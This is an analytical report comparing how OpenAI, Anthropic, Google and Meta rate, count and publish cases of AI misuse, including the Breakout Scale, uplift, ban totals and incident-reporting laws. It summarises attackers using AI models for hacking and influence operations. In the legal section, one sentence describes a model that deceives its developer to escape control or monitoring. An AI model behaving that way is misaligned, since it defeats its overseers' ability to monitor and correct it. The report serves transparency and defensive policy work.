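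The Burke Institute rating may deserve the same scrutiny. OpenAI chose the low end of Category Three, citing "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences", but most of the posts had few views. The main evidence of a larger audience seems to be the 10,000 to 20,000 followers on each of the operation's Telegram channels. Followers can be fake or come with a hijacked account. In the "VAGue Focus" case, OpenAI itself warned against trusting a count of 17,000 followers on an account that had probably been hijacked.

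"Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" are the first operations that OpenAI has rated as high-impact, according to Johnson, who connects the ratings to fact-checks and official denials. Nimmo's definition of Category Five refers to amplification by prominent people, not denials, but a minister who denies a rumour also spreads it, so the rating is defensible. A government's public denial is arguably also a concrete action, which would put the operation in Category Six. "Bogus Bylines" is a clearer fit for Category Four because its articles appeared in real publications. Many of those articles attracted hardly any comments or reactions, but a high category reflects how far the material spread, not whether it persuaded anyone.

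Anthropic seems to apply the scale somewhat differently. It gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, even though it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. The operation looks more like a Two by the standard OpenAI used for "High Five".

It is also unclear how broadcasting affects Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic gave the Central African operation a Four partly because of daily broadcasts on a radio station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner had created and funded the station. The Iranian exile network also had television and radio, but Anthropic gave it a Two because the network distributed the content through its own media. Anthropic may have rated the Central African operation higher because local news outlets also carried its material. Anthropic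 gave no category to four accounts that wrote for Russian state media, although some of their output was broadcast.

The scale also misses operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes this criticism and quotes Anthropic's own call for ways to assess operations that build relationships. In the Iranian exile network, for example, operators had Claude copy a real activist's writing style from roughly 8,400 Telegram posts and then chat with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. The operators also built detailed profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Such an operation could seriously harm a few people without rising above Category Two. In "VAGue Focus", OpenAI rated only the public posts and said it had too little evidence to judge the covert approaches.

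A low rating can also result from early detection. In Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), Nimmo says the operations in the June 2025 collection were largely disrupted in their early stages. Without the disruption, such an operation might have grown, or it might have had little effect anyway.

### What AI adds

The Breakout Scale measures what an operation achieved, whether or not AI contributed. Uplift is the difference that AI made, which Anthropic judges by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic describes uplift both as a boost in capability and as the extra harm done, but an attacker who works twice as fast with AI and never breaks into a target has gained capability without causing more harm.

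For speed, one example is an attack in which suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. For scale, Anthropic describes a lone hacktivist who targeted 42 European organisations and got inside at least 14. Anthropic does not define depth, but the term seems to cover how far an attacker can get into unfamiliar systems and material. For instance, GTG-20006 spent several days taking apart a stolen drone vision system and worked out its components, suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

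These figures describe what people did with AI. Anthropic has not measured what the same people could have done without it, and relies on its investigators' judgement that such campaigns would until recently have required many skilled operators. That is plausible, but the comparison should be with someone using ordinary software, not someone working by hand. One criminal's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys, but an existing scanning tool did the searching, and conventional scripts can download files in bulk. AI might have helped mainly by letting one person build the system faster, though the question Easterly raised remains open.

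In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that attackers were adding AI to old methods rather than gaining new offensive capabilities. Google had reached a similar view in January, reporting "productivity gains", but by November it was describing AI-enabled malware in active use. Anthropic now says that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different baselines. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic compares an attacker with the same attacker before AI. In one of its cases, a Chinese operative who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria in the local dialect. This would not count as a novel capability, because translation is nothing new, but the operative could hardly have done it alone. Anthropic agrees with OpenAI that the methods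 are mostly familiar, and says that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely novel technique. Google's November 2025 finding concerns where attackers put the AI, in this case inside malware that calls a model while it runs. That design is new, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous than ordinary malware.

Judgments of impact also depend on when they were made. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbots, whereas by September GTG-1002 had Claude running much of an operation. OpenAI published its verdict after that attack but before Anthropic reported it. The verdict described activity on OpenAI's own platform, so it didn't contradict Anthropic's account. But the GTG-1002 framework shows that at least one group was already building its operation around a model, so the verdict shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

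OpenAI's verdict on hacking is also more than a year old. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) lists only scams, influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting", and the company's reports since then have covered only influence operations. Comparing OpenAI's verdict with Anthropic's from September 2026 would therefore mean comparing different periods as well as different companies.

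OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent assessments are much closer on influence operations. OpenAI found that "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no real engagement, and that the widest audiences came through state media outlets that already had them.

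## Which cases are published and what the totals count

All these assessments rest on cases that the companies selected themselves, and Anthropic deliberately chooses untypical ones. Meta chooses cases based on how severe the harm is, how attackers are adapting and whether others could learn from the case, according to its *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first half of 2026. The exception is influence operations, where it aims to report every network it disrupts. A drop in the influence operations Meta publishes would therefore probably mean it had found fewer, while a drop in scam cases might only mean it had chosen another subject.

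In the introductions to its October 2025 and February 2026 collections, OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the cases, but it generalises from them. In February, it wrote that the cases illustrate how threat actors "typically" combine AI with other tools. That is plausible, but the published cases can't show what is typical unless the unpublished ones are similar.

Google's early research started from groups it already tracked, so it was more likely to find known state hackers than unknown criminals. Google also drew on Mandiant's investigations for its May 2026 edition, so the cases in that edition are not limited to Gemini.

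Tips also affect what gets published. Meta found a network in Ghana in late 2024 after OpenAI shared information about a small part of it. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, gave OpenAI the tip that led to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI's report on fraudsters in Cambodia. That report came out on 31 July, so OpenAI's shorter reports since June 2026 have not been limited to influence operations.

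### Harm areas

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven harm areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. OpenAI's October 2025 collection covers hacking, scams, influence operations and abuses linked to authoritarian governments. The last category includes proposals for systems to monitor social media, which Anthropic would presumably classify as surveillance. Neither that collection nor the February one contains a case about biological or conventional weapons.

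Google's January 2025 report covered hacking and influence operations, and by February 2026 Google had added distillation. Meta's two 2026 reports include drug cartels, terrorist organisations and "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, but most of this concerns Meta's social platforms rather than its AI models.

When a report omits an area of harm, it is as hard to know why as when a company publishes no report. One possible reason is that the company decided publishing was too risky.

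A model's absence from the published cases is weak evidence that it is misused less. Anthropic says that only one of its September cases, a case of distillation, involved its Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, and that these models have strong safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic chose the cases and doesn't say how much people used each model.

### The published totals

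Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI "disrupted and reported over 40 networks." This total excludes any network that OpenAI shut down without writing about it, so it depends on how much OpenAI published as well as on how much misuse there was.

Google counted groups, and The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) put the total at more than 57 threat actors. The hacking groups that Google listed for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia come to a little over 40, so the larger figure apparently includes influence operations. The ranking of countries depends on whether one counts groups or use. China had about twice as many hacking groups as Iran, but Iranian groups used Gemini the most. *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), from the American think tank FDD, also puts Iran first.

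Meta counts accounts. *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports that Meta disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres in the first half of 2025, but Meta's integrity reports for the first half of 2026 give 10.9 million for all of 2025. The two figures must count different things, because a full year can't have a lower total than its first half. The first covers Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the second presumably covers fewer services. Neither figure measures AI misuse, since scammers can open accounts without AI.

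The largest recent figure from an AI developer is in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026): 11.4 million banned accounts in six months.

| Company | Figure | Period | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Over 40 | February 2024 to October 2025 | Networks disrupted and reported |
| Google | More than 57 | 2024 | Threat actors using Gemini |
| Meta | Nearly 12 million | January to June 2025 | Scam-centre accounts on three apps |
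| Meta | 10.9 million | 2025 | Scam-centre accounts removed |
| Anthropic | 11.4 million | January to June 2026 | Accounts banned on any grounds |

Anthropic has published its number of bans for four half-years:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
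| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures. The first version of the page, *Platform Security* (2025), mentioned bans only for breaches of the Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total could therefore include someone who opened an account from an unsupported country to do homework, as well as a ransomware gang. Anthropic had already listed these grounds when it published the 1.45 million figure, so the new wording alone doesn't explain the increase.

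### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic has published much more detail about a very small share of the accounts it has banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts in 2025, about 2,500 for every account in the study.

The researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

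About 84% of the accounts used Claude for evading defences and 69% for developing capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a victim's network. Most of this activity was preparation, but in Anthropic's September case studies, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations. The periods overlap only partly, so attackers' habits may have changed, but much of the difference probably comes from which cases Anthropic chose to publish. The case studies alone would give a distorted idea of what most banned hackers did with Claude.

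The study also gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these components instead of multiplying them so that an account can still score highly when one component is missing, for example when someone has built working malware but has no known victim. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

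The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also say that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing, but they don't give a count for each half, and the share of riskier accounts can rise without any increase in the number of attackers. Accounts that used lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group, partly because the scoring gives such techniques heavy weight.

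The number of techniques an actor used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude link the stages of an attack, and ATT&CK has no codes for that.

The researchers use "account" and "actor" interchangeably, although one person can hold several accounts. They also contributed results to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, so figures in the two publications include some of the same accounts.

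### Why the totals can't be added or ranked

A single account can be part of a large operation. In February 2026, OpenAI described banning one ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A social media company could count thousands of accounts for the same operation that OpenAI counted as one.

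In the Ghana case, Meta removed 75 accounts and one Page, while OpenAI would count one network. Adding the two companies' totals would count the same operation twice, in different units. The "A2Z" match between OpenAI and Anthropic creates a similar risk of double-counting actors.

The totals also can't be used to rank companies by how common misuse is, because they lack denominators such as the number of active accounts. A thousand bans would affect 1% of accounts on a service with 100,000 active accounts, but 0.001% on one with 100 million.

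Readers would also need to know how many accounts the company flagged and what share it banned. OpenAI says a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate text or fix code could be innocent or part of an attack. Two companies that flag the same accounts could therefore ban very different numbers of them.

The published totals also don't measure how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals it received, up from about 3% in the previous period. But some people with good grounds to appeal never do.

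The totals also don't show how long misuse went on before the company detected it. A scammer banned within an hour and one banned after six months each add one to the total, though the second could have done far more harm. A company that bans people quickly may record more bans, because the same person keeps coming back with new accounts.

The number of bans a company publishes can rise even when misuse falls. Suppose that 10,000 people misuse a company's model in one year, and the company finds and bans 20% of them, or 2,000. The next year only 6,000 people misuse the model, but better classifiers help the company find and ban 60% of them, or 3,600. Misuse has fallen by 40%, while the published total has risen by 80%. Now suppose that the new classifiers also wrongly ban one in every thousand of the company's ten million ordinary users. That adds 10,000 bans and brings the total to 13,600,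 nearly three-quarters of which are mistakes.

Anthropic's child-safety figures may show a similar effect. In late 2024, Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation reports, and the only detection tool it mentioned was one that recognises known images. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from a classifier that can recognise new material. The classifier found cases that the older method would have missed, so at least part of the increase reflects better detection. The unit also changed from pieces of content to reports.

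OpenAI has published one ratio, an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for scams. This is more informative than a bare count, but OpenAI can only include the scams it recognises. A scammer who asks for an ordinary translation may not appear in the estimate.

### An attempt to use the figures

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure incidents relative to AI use. The paper is about insurance for AI agents, and its lead author works for a company that sells it. It combines media-reported incidents, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents, then divides this by an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over the period.

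The paper treats this as an indication of direction rather than a measurement. It warns that company disclosures reflect spending on detection, that the criteria change over time, and that the figures mix harm that happened with harm that a company prevented. A banned account could belong in either category. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1 times from 2024 to 2025, while its message volume grew 5.8 times, a similarity the paper considers consistent with detection bias.

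OpenAI's removal of a feature called discoverable links accounted for over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024. One analysis of the data left those actions out. Counting them would have made a product decision look like a surge in abuse.

The overall decline held in almost every test. The exception was the test that removed both media reports and lawsuits, leaving only the company disclosures. The ratio then rose sharply, partly because data for 2023 were missing. The disclosures are too weak to support a trend by themselves. Anthropic's figure for early 2026 is more than five times the number of bans for all of 2025, so adding it to the index would make incidents appear to surge regardless of what attackers were doing.

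### What the companies share privately

The companies tell each other things that they don't publish. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the members of this industry body signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They share three kinds of information:

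- flaws in models, such as ways around safeguards
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including details of threat actors
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biology or hacking

Members may use the information only for safety and security. The agreement is deliberately narrow, so an ordinary romance scam or propaganda campaign may not fit any of the three categories. The Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe them or say how many cases members shared. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that the details of how the agreement works in practice were unclear.

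The Forum attributes the secrecy mostly to legal and commercial concerns. Companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, and they must also avoid breaking competition law. These obstacles are real, but the Forum represents the companies that benefit from confidentiality.

Companies also worry about tipping off attackers. OpenAI's October 2025 collection offers some evidence that attackers read about how others detect them. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the dashes or apparently took them out by hand. That risk is a good reason to keep a detection method private, but not to withhold the number of active accounts.

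Privacy is a third reason to withhold details. Anthropic anonymised the data in its 832-account study, and OpenAI blacked out parts of the scammers' documents it published. Victims' names and conversations should be kept private, but companies can usually publish totals and dates without exposing anyone.

### What the law requires

New laws on AI incidents won't fill most of these gaps. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect in January 2027. All three require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically.

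Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Ordinary misuse, such as using a chatbot to steal someone's savings or write fake comments for propaganda, would not qualify because it neither causes harm of this kind nor involves a model deceiving its developer. Even GTG-1002's espionage would probably fall outside the definition, based on the facts Anthropic has published.

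Arnold and Llerena want lower reporting thresholds, so that governments learn of dangers before people are hurt. They point out that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions could overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Both concerns are reasonable. Periodic totals would help with both, because a company could report thousands of minor cases together instead of filing a notice for each one.

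A standard for misuse reports could include OpenAI's separation of AI activity from other activity, Google's status labels for malware, Meta's account counts and Anthropic's technical indicators. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers already calls for a timeline, the harm caused, the people affected and the corrective actions after a serious incident.

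The standard would have to add the dates of first activity, detection and ban, and a shared case number so that an operation reported by two companies is counted once. For the totals, it would need the numbers of active accounts, flagged accounts, bans by reason and overturned bans, and a note of any change in detection methods. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows that companies can work with fixed formats. It comes with standard templates that EU law requires, although these cover content moderation and complaints, not investigations of threat actors.
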